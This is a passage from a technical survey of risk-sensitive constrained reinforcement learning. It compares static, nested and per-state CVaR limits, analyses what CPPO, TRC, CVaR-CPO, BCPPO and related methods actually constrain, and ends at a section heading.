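Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, also describe nested CVaR as too optimistic in some cases and too conservative in others. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that nested CVaR does not necessarily measure the tail of the overall return, but they emphasise that it tends to produce overly conservative behaviour.

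Nested CVaR is rarely a safe substitute for static CVaR. Iancu and colleagues report the exact conditions for a two-step tree with N equally likely branches at each step. If both steps use the same α below 1, nested CVaR is at least as high as static CVaR for every possible cost only if α is at most 1/N. When α is that small, the worst fraction α at each step lies within a single branch, so nested CVaR equals the highest possible cost.

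They also give an upper bound on nested CVaR for any tree and any probabilities. Over T random steps, nested CVaR at level α is at most static CVaR at level α^T. With two steps and α = 0.1, nested CVaR cannot exceed the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes. With ten steps, the 1% becomes one in ten billion, so over long episodes the bound allows values close to the worst possible cost.

A nested measure can be a reliable upper bound on static CVaR if its level changes between steps. Applying CVaR at the first step and the worst case at every later step always gives such a bound. Applying the worst case first and CVaR later can give a value below static CVaR. This happens in the insurance example, where the worse exam result still has a CVaR of only 7.5.

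The lowest nested upper bound that holds for every cost is only slightly less strict. For a state that an episode reaches with probability P, it uses the worst-case cost of what follows if P is 1 − α or less. If P is higher, it uses CVaR at level (P − 1 + α)/P. At α = 0.1, a state with P = 0.95 has a level of about 0.053, and every state with P of 0.9 or less gets the worst case. In most tasks, episodes soon spread over many states, so this bound also approaches the worst possible cost.

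### What a nested limit guarantees

Suppose that nested CVaR from the start state is at most d, and let T be the number of steps at which anything random happens. The episode then stays within budget with probability at least (1 − α)^T. The proof follows the nested values through the episode:

1. At each step, N_t(s_t) is the CVaR of c_t + N_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). VaR is never above CVaR, so this sum exceeds N_t(s_t) with probability at most α, whatever happened earlier.
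2. With probability at least (1 − α)^T, the sum therefore stays at or below N_t(s_t) at every random step.
3. In such an episode, each step cost is at most N_t(s_t) − N_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). Adding up these differences cancels every nested value except the first, so C ≤ N₀(s₀) ≤ d.

At α = 0.1, the bound is 90% for one random step, 35% for ten and less than 1% for 44. For 1,000 steps it is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so it guarantees nothing of practical value.

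A simple example shows that the loss can occur. An episode has up to ten steps, and each step has a 5% chance of a failure that ends the episode at a cost of 25.02. An episode without a failure costs nothing. At every step, failure makes up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, so each step halves the gap between the nested value and 25.02. After ten steps, nested CVaR is 25.02 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 24.996, which is under a budget of 25. But the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, so about 40% of episodes exceed the budget.

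As the chance of failure per step rises towards 10% and the cost of a failure falls towards 25, nested CVaR can stay under the budget while the fraction of episodes over budget approaches 65%. The bound for ten steps is also 65%, so no stronger percentile guarantee at d can hold in general.

These episodes go over budget by only 0.02. A nested limit does restrict larger overruns, and this restriction does not weaken with the length of the episode. The reason is an extension of the argument for start states. Select any set of episodes from a state s that makes up a fraction z of all episodes from there, and spread the set's total cost-to-go over all of them. The claim is that

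contribution of the set ≤ (α + (1 − α)z) × N(s)

The proof works back from the end:

1. After the last step, the cost-to-go and the nested value are both zero, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds at every next state s′. Let z′ be the fraction of the episodes through s′ that belong to the set, and let u′ = α + (1 − α)z′. The current step cost c contributes cz′, which is at most cu′. Later costs contribute at most u′N(s′). Together they contribute at most u′(c + N(s′)).
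3. Average this over the next states. The weights u′ are never above 1, and their average is u = α + (1 − α)z. With such weights, the average of u′(c + N(s′)) is at most u times the CVaR of c + N(s′) at level u.
4. Since u is at least α, and CVaR falls as the level rises, the result is at most u times the CVaR at level α, which is uN(s).

Different choices of the set give different guarantees. If it contains all episodes, z = 1 and the claim becomes E[C] ≤ d. If it contains the worst fraction α, dividing by α gives

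static CVaR ≤ (2 − α)d

A nested limit guarantees the same ceiling on static CVaR as separate limits at the start states. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, that ceiling is 47.5, so at most 10% of episodes cost more than 47.5. A nested limit of 13.1 would guarantee the original static limit of 25, but it would rule out the policy in the ten-step example.

Finally, let the set contain every episode that costs x or more, for some x above d. Its contribution is at least xz, and rearranging the inequality gives

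P( C ≥ x ) ≤ αd / ( x − (1 − α)d )

With the same numbers, the nested limit guarantees that at most 33% of episodes have a cost of 30 or more, and at most 3.2% have a cost of 100 or more. A static limit of 25 lowers these bounds to 8.3% and 2.5%. The nested guarantee is therefore much weaker just above the budget but only a little weaker far above it.

When many independent risks add up, a nested CVaR limit forces a policy to be far more cautious than a static limit with the same budget. This supports the intuition, repeated in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), that nested CVaR keeps the agent out of catastrophic states. But the extra caution depends on the task. The protection against very high-cost episodes that a nested limit guarantees in every task is slightly weaker than that of static CVaR.

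When start states vary, the same results hold if the nested CVaR is within the limit from every start state. If only its average over start states is within the limit, then only the limit on mean cost still holds, as when ordinary CVaRs are averaged.

### The effect of discounting

Everything so far concerns undiscounted costs. Lim and Malik, as well as Muni and colleagues, apply static CVaR to a discounted total, which keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. A limit on the CVaR of this total gives a correct percentile guarantee for discounted cost, but it can guarantee very little about the costs an episode actually incurs.

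Take γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, numbered from 0, with a unit cost at each of steps 900 to 999. The discounted total is

γ⁹⁰⁰ × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ) ≈ 0.0075

The actual episode cost is 100. If every episode went this way, the discounted CVaR would also be 0.0075 at every α, because all episodes would have the same cost. A larger γ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since even at γ = 0.999 the same costs add only about 39 to the discounted total.

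A discounted limit of 25 therefore allows a higher total cost when the costs come later in the episode. In the running tasks, where each step above the speed limit costs 1, a policy can meet the cost limit by speeding at only the first 28 steps, or by speeding at every step from 138 to the end. The second policy's undiscounted cost is 862, more than 34 times the cost limit.

Rescaling the budget corrects this only for one pattern of costs. If a total cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted total is about 2.5, so a discounted limit of 2.5 would match the real budget. But a policy could meet that limit and still speed at each of the last 633 steps.

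Discounting affects nested CVaR in the same way, and it can hide how strict the nested calculation is. In the example with a 2% chance of a unit cost at each of 1,000 steps, nested CVaR without discounting is 200, far above a limit of 25. With γ = 0.99, the step values of 0.2 add up to only 20, so the policy meets a discounted nested limit of 25. But its undiscounted static CVaR is still about 28, and about 11% of its episodes have an undiscounted cost above 25, so it narrowly fails both the static limit and the percentile guarantee.

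### The guarantees side by side

The table shows what a limit of d on each quantity guarantees. The last column gives the tightest general upper bound on the static CVaR of undiscounted episode cost.

| Quantity at most d | Percentile guarantee: P(C > d) ≤ α | CVaR guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | Yes | d |
| CVaR from every start state | Yes | (2 − α)d |
| Average CVaR over start states | No; only E[C] ≤ d | d/α |
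| Average re-applied CVaR over all visited states | No | No useful ceiling |
| Nested CVaR from every start state | No; P(C ≤ d) ≥ (1 − α)^T and E[C] ≤ d | (2 − α)d |
| Static CVaR of discounted cost | Only for discounted cost | No useful ceiling when costs can come late |

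## Find what a PPO or trust-region method constrains

A trained policy's guarantee depends on which quantity training kept within the limit. The constraint formula near the start of a paper is weak evidence of which quantity that was, because the critic may estimate a different one and the policy update may reduce a third. Most of the methods below are on-policy, meaning each update uses only episodes from the current policy.

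### Five places to look

1. The stated constraint. Is the quantity inside the CVaR a total cost, a total reward or the cost of one step? Does the CVaR cover all episodes, or the future from a given state?
2. The critic's target. Does the critic predict a mean, a second moment or a distribution, and does its input include the cost already spent?
3. The cost term in the policy loss. What number multiplies each action's log-probability or probability ratio?
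4. The multiplier's update. What number does the algorithm compare with the budget, and does the budget stay fixed?
5. The reported measure. Is it the quantity in the stated constraint, computed from whole test episodes?

The notation in each place shows whether the number comes from a whole episode or a single state. A number indexed only by episode, such as the total cost of episode i, comes from a whole episode. A function of state and action describes a single state, even if the algorithm then averages it over a large batch.

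Whether a finished run meets the limit depends mostly on how the multiplier is updated. The multiplier stops changing only when the number used to update it equals the budget, or when the multiplier is zero and that number is below the budget. A run that has settled therefore meets the limit on that number, whatever the critic predicts. The critic and the policy loss determine how the policy reaches that point. If they measure the wrong thing, the policy may give up reward unnecessarily, or training may never settle.

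Trust-region methods in the style of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) use no multiplier and instead include the constraint in the small optimization problem that each update solves. The constraint is written as its current value plus a predicted change. These two parts need separate checks, because one can describe whole episodes even when the other does not.

### CPPO limits low returns, not costs

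Ying and colleagues' CVaR proximal policy optimization (CPPO) has no separate safety cost. It constrains D, the discounted sum of rewards in an episode, by requiring D to average at least β over the worst fraction α of episodes. This is a static CVaR limit if negative reward is counted as cost. It ensures that D falls below β in at most a fraction α of episodes, but a walking robot rewarded for speed could meet this limit and still run into hazards.

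The paper uses return because it aims for robustness. Ying and colleagues prove a bound on the reward a policy loses when the environment's dynamics or the agent's observations change. The bound depends on the gap between the expected returns from the best and worst states. Raising the worst state's value would narrow the gap, but that value is hard to estimate. They use the CVaR of episode returns instead because every sampled episode gives an exact return.

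With a threshold ν and a multiplier λ, the training problem is to minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ,

−E[D] + λ × ( E[(ν − D)⁺]/α − ν + β )

The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. The gradient is therefore a sum over steps:

−E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × ( D − (λ/α)(ν − D)⁺ ) ]

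The factor in the last brackets is the same for every step of an episode. With ν = 100 and α = 0.1, each action in an episode with a return of 80 gets a penalty of 200λ, while actions in an episode with a return of 120 get no penalty.

The detailed pseudocode replaces the reward part of this gradient with PPO's clipped objective and an ordinary critic, but keeps the tail part as it stands. The updates of ν and λ also use the returns of whole episodes. The risk calculation in CPPO is thus static throughout, and the critic has no part in it. (The pseudocode gives the PPO term a sign that would lower the reward, which anyone reimplementing it should reverse.)

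The limit β changes during training. After each round, CPPO resets it to the average return of the worst K of the last N episodes, with K/N larger than α. Suppose the worst ten of 100 episodes have an average return of 100 and the next ten an average of 200. With α = 0.1 and K/N = 0.2, β becomes 150, which the current policy fails because its worst 10% of episodes average only 100. If the policy improves, β rises too. A policy that has stopped changing can meet this limit only if its worst K returns are all equal, so λ keeps growing and the finished policy satisfies no fixed limit.

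The experiments don't measure the tail either. Ying and colleagues report mean return on five simulated walking and swimming tasks. With the one-legged Hopper robot, for example, CPPO averages 3,145 and PPO averages 2,726. They also report mean return after changing the robot's mass or adding noise to its observations. These results support the claim of robustness, but they don't show how bad the worst tenth of episodes is.

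### The cost already spent

Replacing CPPO's whole-episode penalty with a tail penalty from a critic can mean that training no longer optimizes the static CVaR objective. The change is a natural refinement because the whole-episode penalty looks crude beside the step-by-step advantages that PPO normally uses.

For a cost constraint with a fixed threshold, the penalty on an episode is (C − ν)⁺/α. Suppose ν = 25, α = 0.1, and the agent will incur only a few more units of cost from its current state. One more unit adds 10 to the penalty if the agent has already accumulated 30, but nothing if it has accumulated 5, because the episode will then end well below 25. The state can be identical in both cases, since the agent's position and speed and the layout of the hazards don't record past costs. A critic that receives only this state must assign both cases the same value.

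The error depends on the critic's target. If the target is the tail penalty on cost-to-go, the critic treats every state as the start of a new episode, which amounts to re-applying CVaR at each state with a fixed threshold. When an episode has already incurred 30 units of cost and only a few more remain, the critic predicts a penalty of zero, so nothing discourages further cost even though the episode is over budget.

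A critic can instead learn to predict the penalty on the whole episode, which arrives at the end. Its output in a state is then an average over the histories that lead there. If half the visits come after 5 spent and half after 30, one more unit adds 5 on average. For a policy that also receives only the state, this average is correct. Such a policy has the same action probabilities after both histories, so only the average effect can guide its update. (A policy that also receives the cost spent could do better.)

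Bootstrapping introduces the error, because it evaluates an action by the critic's output in the next state instead of by the rest of the episode. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, but one adds a unit of cost and the other adds none. Neither action is penalized at this step, because the penalty comes only at the end of the episode. The critic's output in the next state is also the same for both, because its input doesn't include the extra unit. The two actions therefore have equal bootstrapped advantages, and the extra cost doesn't affect the update.

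Most PPO and trust-region code uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends one-step and longer estimates and gives the critic's prediction error k steps ahead a weight of about w to the power k. Kim and Oh set w to 0.97. Ignoring discounting, a final penalty 100 steps away then has a weight of 0.048, so a unit of penalty that should count as 10 counts as about 0.5. At w = 0.95 it counts as 0.06. At w = 1 the estimate uses the whole remaining episode, which removes this bias but also most of the noise reduction from the critic.

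Whole-trajectory gradients avoid the problem because no critic estimates the tail term. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published one for CVaR in 2015, and Chow and colleagues developed one for CVaR constraints, which CPPO adopts. For a given ν, the gradient estimate is correct on average for episodes from the current policy, but it is noisy. At α = 0.1 and with ν near the VaR, about 90 of 100 episodes add nothing to the tail term, and each of the remaining ten gives all its actions the same weight. For example, an episode that costs 45 gives each action a weight of 200, even if a single collision caused the whole cost.

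The evidence on how much this noise matters is mixed:

- Kim and Oh applied CPPO to a cost limit of 0.025 in two simulated navigation tasks. The number of violations fluctuated widely during training, and the final CVaR estimates were 0.124 and 0.052. They attribute this to the variance of CVaR estimates from samples.
- Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, describe direct use of the whole-trajectory gradient as fragile, and found CPPO unstable and slow to converge.
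- Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, wrote their own cost-based version of CPPO. It had a lower tail cost than PPO with a mean-cost multiplier in all five of their tasks, though its return was less than a quarter as high in two of them.

The noise is a real handicap, then, but tuning and implementation seem to matter a good deal.

### TRC measures whole episodes but updates on cost-to-go

Kim and Oh's TRC, for trust region CVaR, does constrain cost. Its limit is on the CVaR of the discounted total cost, with random start states:

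CVaR_α( Σₜ γᵗcₜ ) ≤ d/(1 − γ)

The budget d is therefore on a per-step scale. Kim and Oh use d = 0.025, which at γ = 0.99 would allow a discounted total of 2.5.

TRC has two cost critics. V(s) predicts the mean discounted cost-to-go from a state, and S(s) predicts the mean of its square. Averaging each over start states gives the mean μ and second moment m of the total cost, so the variance is σ² = m − μ². Under the Gaussian assumption, the CVaR is μ + kσ, with k about 1.65 at the paper's tail level of α = 0.125. Both critics take only the current state as input, but no cost has accumulated at the start of an episode, so the cost-to-go there equals the total cost.

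TRC also pools the start states before it computes σ, so differences between them count as risk. In the earlier example, half the start states always lead to a cost of 1.9 times the budget and the rest to no cost. The average of the start states' CVaRs is within budget, but TRC's formula at α = 0.1 gives 2.6 times the budget. The current value in TRC's constraint is therefore a static CVaR, apart from the Gaussian assumption.

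The predicted change is not. To estimate the moments under a new policy, TRC adds up advantages over the states that the current policy visits:

new μ ≈ μ + Σₜ γᵗ E[A_V(sₜ, aₜ)]

new m ≈ m + Σₜ γ²ᵗ E[A_S(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here A_V and A_S are how much an action adds to V and to S, averaged over the new policy's actions. The total cost is the cost so far plus the cost to come, so its square includes twice the product of the two. The formula for m omits this term, because A_S covers only the square of the cost to come. Without discounting, and with no other cost to come, one more unit of cost raises the squared total by 11 if the cost so far is 5 and by 61 if it is 30, but A_S is 1 in both cases.

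Kim and Oh make up for this by proving an upper bound on the new CVaR, which is the approximation above plus a term that grows with the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities. They then drop that term, as CPO does, because keeping it would force very small updates. In CPO, the dropped term is a product of two factors that both shrink as the policies get closer, so it becomes negligible for small updates, but in TRC's bound part of the second factor does not shrink. TRC's dropped term, which includes the missing product of past and future costs, can be as large as the predicted change.

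For example, suppose an episode has two steps. The first step always costs 1. At the second, the policy with probability p chooses an action that costs 1, and otherwise chooses one that costs 0. Let γ be close to 1 and α = 0.1, so that k = 1.755.

| | μ | m | σ | μ + kσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, p = 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.300 | 1.63 |
| New policy, p = 0.11, true moments | 1.11 | 1.33 | 0.313 | 1.66 |
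| New policy, p = 0.11, TRC's approximation | 1.11 | 1.31 | 0.279 | 1.60 |

Raising p increases the Gaussian CVaR, but TRC's approximation predicts a decrease. An update that used this approximation to reduce risk would therefore make the costly action more likely.

The predicted sign is sometimes right. For a cost late in a long episode, the factor γ²ᵗ makes the change in m negligible, so the predicted effect on CVaR is the effect on the mean multiplied by 1 − kμ/σ. This multiplier is positive when σ is more than k times μ, as it is when costs are rare and irregular. In Kim and Oh's task with a simple point robot, the trained policy's reported mean of 0.003 and CVaR of 0.017 imply a σ of nearly three times the mean. The predicted effect there would have the right sign but be too weak. The approximation is most likely to mislead in tasks with frequent, regular costs.

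The reported CVaR uses a different cost from the one in training. The training cost rises smoothly as the robot approaches a hazard, while the reported cost is the number of entries into hazards divided by the episode length. The reported CVaR is still calculated from the mean and variance with the same Gaussian formula, so it can't show whether the Gaussian assumption fails. The values for three simulated robots are 0.017, 0.016 and 0.019, all under 0.025.

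For the car robot, the mean alone confirms the result. CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, so a mean of 0.002 limits CVaR to about 0.02, even allowing for rounding. For the four-legged robot, the mean of 0.004 allows a CVaR of 0.032, so the policy could be over the limit.

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) extends TRC to use stored episodes from earlier policies. Off-policy TRC still estimates μ and m for the current policy from fresh episodes, and uses stored data only for the predicted change. It restricts updates more when the current policy has moved far from the policies that generated the stored data. The second moment again omits the cost already incurred.

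Kim and Oh bound the error by a multiple of the product of two distances: from the new policy to the current one, and from the new policy to the one that collected the data. If the current policy collected the data, the error should shrink with the square of the update size. In the two-step example it shrinks only in proportion to the update size, so the bound fails there as stated. The paper also defines α inconsistently, dividing by 1 − α in its threshold formula and by α in its Gaussian formula. The algorithm uses the Gaussian formula, where α is the tail fraction.

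### A walking robot with shortened episodes

Zeng and Dixit train a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed, using 2,048 simulated robots in parallel. Like CPPO, their method requires the CVaR of discounted return to be at least β. It differs from CPPO in how it measures an episode. Waiting for every robot to finish would waste time, so the method cuts each run after T steps and fills in the rest with a critic's prediction of the mean:

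D̃ = (discounted rewards over T steps) + γᵀ V(s_T)

The tail penalty is (ν − D̃)⁺, so it ignores all variation after step T. In terms of cost, suppose that every run reaches step T at no cost and then incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.1. The critic replaces this later cost with its mean, 10, in every run. At α = 0.1, the method's estimate of CVaR is therefore 10, while the static CVaR is 100 if discounting is negligible. Replacing later costs with their mean cannot raise CVaR, so with an accurate critic the method never overstates the risk, and it understates it most when T is small. If a run begins in the middle of an episode, D̃ also omits everything before that point.

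The loss clips the tail penalty to keep updates small. As printed, the clip turns off the penalty for actions whose probability has risen by more than a set fraction, and doesn't limit how far an action's probability can fall. By contrast, PPO keeps pushing down the probability of a below-average action if it has risen, and stops once it has fallen by more than a set fraction.

The limit β also changes during training here. After each update, it becomes 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the current VaR of D̃, a schedule Zeng and Dixit choose to keep the constraint active. For returns, VaR is the upper edge of the bad tail and CVaR is the average within it, so CVaR is normally lower. Once the policy settles, β approaches VaR, so the policy violates the limit unless all its tail returns are equal. The multiplier then tends towards the maximum the algorithm allows, and the method amounts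 to PPO with a roughly constant penalty on low returns.

That penalty seems to help. Zeng and Dixit tested the policies in eight altered simulations. With drifting sensor noise or delayed commands, training at α = 0.05 gave nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR, though PPO did best in the two settings closest to training. In 15 trials per policy on a real ramp, success rates were 70% at α = 0.25, 55% at α = 0.05 and 30% for PPO. In this method, α adjusts how cautious the robot is, but it does not give the probability of any specified failure.

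### CVaR-CPO adds the remaining threshold to the state

Zhang and colleagues' CVaR-CPO (2024) deals with spent cost directly. According to He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, it is an on-policy method whose critic predicts the quantiles of the cost distribution, with a network design that keeps them in increasing order. Its state also tracks accumulated cost. In the form that He and colleagues adapt, the extra variable e starts at the threshold ν and changes at each step by

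eₜ₊₁ = (eₜ − cₜ)/γ

This gives eₜ = (ν − discounted cost accumulated so far)/γᵗ. The discounted cost-to-go from step t exceeds eₜ exactly when the discounted total for the episode exceeds ν. Given eₜ, the critic can distinguish a visit to a state after a cost of 5 from a visit to the same state after a cost of 30. He and colleagues likewise explain that without the extra variable, a critic cannot distinguish states that follow different cost histories.

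CVaR-CPO's multiplier update uses the critic's value in the start state, where the predicted tail covers the cost of the whole episode. The multiplier and the critic's input therefore suit a static limit on discounted cost if the predicted quantiles are accurate and ν is close to the VaR.

There is little independent evidence on CVaR-CPO. In He and colleagues' navigation tests, it reached the goal in 76% of runs and collided in 24%, with an average cost of 3.22. They don't report the CVaR of cost, so their results don't show whether the method meets its limit.

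### BCPPO limits the mean

BCPPO's stated limit is on expected cost, although Hou and colleagues describe the method as tail-risk-aware. It sets its multiplier by comparing the average cost per step in the latest batch with the budget. The tail term penalizes disagreement among five critics, each trained on a different random selection of the data to predict the mean cost-to-go from a state and action. The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of their predictions.

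This penalty's formula comes from option pricing and includes a confidence level of 0.95. The level only helps set a constant that multiplies the standard deviation, though it is easy to mistake for a tail level on episode costs. Hou and colleagues point out that changing the level has the same effect as changing the penalty's weight.

Disagreement between critics reflects limited data or unstable training, not how much costs vary. Suppose a well-explored action leads to a cost of 100 one time in ten and no cost otherwise. Five good critics all predict the mean, 10, so the penalty is close to zero, although the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The multiplier also scales the penalty, so there is no penalty when the multiplier is zero. In the Ant robot task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of recorded updates.

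Hou and colleagues state that BCPPO is not an exact CVaR constraint and gives no safety guarantee. The difference mattered in their tests, where 18 of 175 trained policies across seven methods met the mean budget but had a CVaR above it. They computed CVaR at the 5% level from 20 test episodes per policy, so it equals the cost rate of the worst episode.

### A limit on the worst steps

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the reward or cost of a single step. It pools steps from all episodes, giving later steps less weight because of discounting. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of cost is the average cost of the worst 10% of these weighted steps. This is a fourth quantity, distinct from static, nested and re-applied CVaR. The framework also covers other risk measures in the same family as CVaR.

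This suits PPO very well. For a fixed threshold ν, the constraint involves

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( ν + (cₜ − ν)⁺/α ) ]

which is an ordinary sum of step costs after a change to the cost function. A critic that receives only the current state can estimate it with no loss, because the penalty on one step doesn't depend on earlier steps. Lee and colleagues use PPO unchanged for the policy and adjust ν and the multiplier around it.

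A drawback of step CVaR is that it ignores how costs group into episodes. For example, suppose two policies run in undiscounted episodes of 1,000 steps, and each incurs a cost of 1 on 1% of steps. Every episode costs 10 under the first policy, while under the second, one episode in 100 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. At α = 0.1, both policies have a step CVaR of 0.1, but the static CVaR is 10 for the first and 100 for the second.

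A limit on step CVaR can guarantee a limit on static CVaR if it is low enough. The excesses of single steps over ν add up to at least the excess of the total over Tν, where T is the number of steps. By the threshold formula, static CVaR is therefore at most T times step CVaR. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a step limit of 0.025 is sufficient but strict. When each step costs 0 or 1 and fewer than a fraction α of steps cost anything, step CVaR is the fraction of costly steps divided by α. The step limit then becomes a limit on the mean, and with α = 0.1 it allows an average of only 2.5 costly steps per episode.

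With discounting, the same argument shows that step CVaR divided by 1 − γ is never below the static CVaR of the discounted total.

Lee and colleagues' results fit this reading. In tasks with a speed limit, the threshold settled at the upper quantile of per-step speeds, measured over 100 test episodes. In four navigation tasks, the average cost over the last ten episodes was zero, compared with 38 to 207 for unconstrained PPO. Zero cost satisfies a limit on any version of CVaR, so the navigation results don't show which version the method constrains. Reward sometimes fell sharply, from 24.3 to 2.6 in the Button task. A limit on each step makes most sense where a single extreme step can cause the damage, such as a speed that would break a joint.

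### Method by method

"Whole episode" below means that the term depends on the total for the episode, including what came before the current step.

| Method | Quantity under the limit | Risk term in the policy update | What training compares with the limit | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | Static CVaR of discounted return | Whole episode | Whole-episode returns; the limit moves | Mean return |
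| TRC | Static CVaR of discounted cost, assuming a Gaussian | Single state; omits cost spent | Moments from the start states, plus the predicted change | Gaussian CVaR of hazard entries per step |
| Off-policy TRC | As for TRC | As for TRC, with stored data | As for TRC, with current moments from fresh episodes | Return and constraint violations |
| CVaR-CPO | Static CVaR of discounted cost | State plus remaining threshold | Critic's value in the start state | Success rate and average cost, in He and colleagues' tests |
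| Zeng and Dixit's method | CVaR of discounted return, with the mean filled in after T steps | First T steps of a run | Shortened runs; the limit moves | Mean and CVaR of return; success rate |
| BCPPO | Mean cost | Single state and action: mean cost and critic disagreement | Mean cost per step | Return, mean cost and worst of 20 episodes |
| Lee and colleagues' method | CVaR of the cost of one step | Single step | Pooled single steps | Return, mean episode cost and speeds at single steps |

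## Find what a per-state cost critic constrains

Off-policy methods store an agent's steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, including steps from earlier policies. They need less new experience than PPO, but a sampled step has no record of the episode it came from, so these methods usually estimate risk with a critic. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of Z(s, a), the discounted cost-to-go after action a in state s. An algorithm can soundly use this distribution to measure the risk of a given policy. But choosing actions by the CVaR of Z(s, a) can produce a policy with a needlessly high static CVaR.

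### Measuring a fixed policy

For a fixed policy, the critic learns from the relation

Z(s, a) = c + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The equals sign means both sides have the same distribution. Training repeatedly moves the left side towards the right. As Lim and Malik recount, Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that each exact update shrinks the largest error over all states and actions by at least a factor of γ, where the error is the average gap between matching quantiles. The predictions therefore converge to the true distributions from any starting point. In principle, training can use old data, because a stored step still shows what can follow from s and a, and a′ comes from the current policy.

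At the start of an episode, where cost-to-go equals total cost, the critic gives the static CVaR of discounted cost in three steps:

1. Draw many start states, and draw an action for each from the policy.
2. Merge the critic's predicted quantiles for all of them into one list.
3. Average the most expensive fraction α of the list.

With 1,000 start states, 100 quantiles each and α = 0.1, the last step averages the 10,000 highest values. Averaging the CVaRs of the individual start states would understate the tail.

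The answer depends on the critic's accuracy. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that if the predicted quantiles for a state and action have a root-mean-square error of δ, their CVaR is off by at most δ/√α. At α = 0.1, a quantile error of 2 can produce a CVaR error of 6.3. The paper suggests subtracting this margin from the budget but omits it in its experiments because δ is unknown, citing the critic's low training loss as evidence that δ is small. This evidence is weak because the loss compares the critic with targets that come partly from the critic's own predictions, so it can be low when both are wrong. In 1,000-step episodes, only one step in 1,000 is a start state, so the loss also mostly reflects accuracy in other states.

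### Choosing actions by per-state CVaR

Many distributional methods choose the action whose Z(s, a) has the best CVaR at a fixed α, and train the critic assuming the agent will do the same in the next state. According to Lim and Malik's Proposition 1, this rule can miss either the static or the nested optimum, even when the best policy depends only on the current state.

They illustrate the problem with three small decision processes. Converted to costs, and with α = 0.5, each offers a sure cost of 0.98 or a gamble that costs 0 or 1:

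- Early choice: the agent chooses before anything random happens. The gamble has two steps, each of which fails with probability 0.6, and it costs 1 only if both fail.
- Two successes: the agent again chooses first. Each step of the gamble succeeds with probability 0.6, and the gamble costs 0 only if both succeed.
- Late choice: the first random step comes before the choice. With probability 0.4 the episode ends at no cost. Otherwise the agent chooses between the sure cost and a second step that costs 1 with probability 0.6.

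| Process | Static CVaR, gamble / sure | Nested CVaR, gamble / sure | Per-state rule picks | Optimum it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early choice | 0.72 / 0.98 | 1 / 0.98 | gamble | nested |
| Two successes | 1 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.98 | sure cost | nested |
| Late choice | 0.72 / 0.98 | 1 / 0.98 | sure cost | static |

The early and late processes, which Lim and Malik use in their proof, contain the same gamble. It leads to a cost of 1 in 36% of episodes, so its static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. An agent that chooses at the start uses this value and gambles. An agent that chooses after the first failure faces a 60% chance of a cost of 1. Since 60% is more than the worst half of outcomes, the CVaR from that point is 1. The agent therefore takes the sure cost of 0.98, which raises the static CVaR from 0.72 to 0.98.

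The rule fails on both counts in Gagne and Dayan's variant of the two-stage example, where the rare cost is 7, because the static, nested and per-state agents all act differently.

In the late-choice process with a budget of 0.8, the gamble meets the static limit, but the per-state rule picks the sure cost and exceeds that limit. The percentile guarantee also fails under that rule, because 60% of episodes cost more than 0.8 and α allows only 50%.

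With a budget of 0.99, both choices meet the static limit. But a limit on CVaR at the moment of choice rules out the gamble, because its CVaR at that point is 1. If the gamble earns more reward, the agent ends up with less reward and a higher static CVaR.

### Exact evaluation can still lead to a worse policy

The gap can be much larger than in these processes. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two consecutive decisions. At each one, a risky action earns 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise, while a safe action always loses 5. The tail level is α = 0.1, and a higher CVaR is better because these are rewards.

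Suppose the agent's initial policy takes the risky action at both decisions. The agent then alternates between computing its critic exactly and switching to the actions with the best per-state CVaR.

| Stage | First action, second action | CVaR of total return | Mean total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | risky, risky | 79 | 178 |
| After one switch | risky, safe | −15 | 84 |
| After two switches | safe, safe | −10 | −10 |

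At the start, both risky actions lose in only 1% of episodes. The worst tenth consists of that 1%, with a return of −20, and another 9% with a return of 90, so the CVaR is 79. (The paper's main figure misprints it as 7.9.) But at the second decision, the worst tenth of outcomes is −10 for the risky action and −5 for the safe one, so the agent switches to the safe action. The safe action then also looks better at the first decision. From then on, the agent keeps choosing the safe action at both decisions and loses 10 in every episode.

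Every evaluation was correct, but the switches fail because CVaR with a fixed α is not time-consistent. Zhou and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind are not guaranteed to reach the best risk value unless the risk measure is the mean or a linear function of it.

Ties cause a separate problem in their proof. If the safe action loses 10, the two actions have the same CVaR at the second decision. But the risky action at the first decision is worth 79 if the agent breaks that tie by taking the risky action, and −20 if it takes the safe one. An algorithm that breaks ties at random may therefore never converge.

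### WCSAC: from episodes to replayed states

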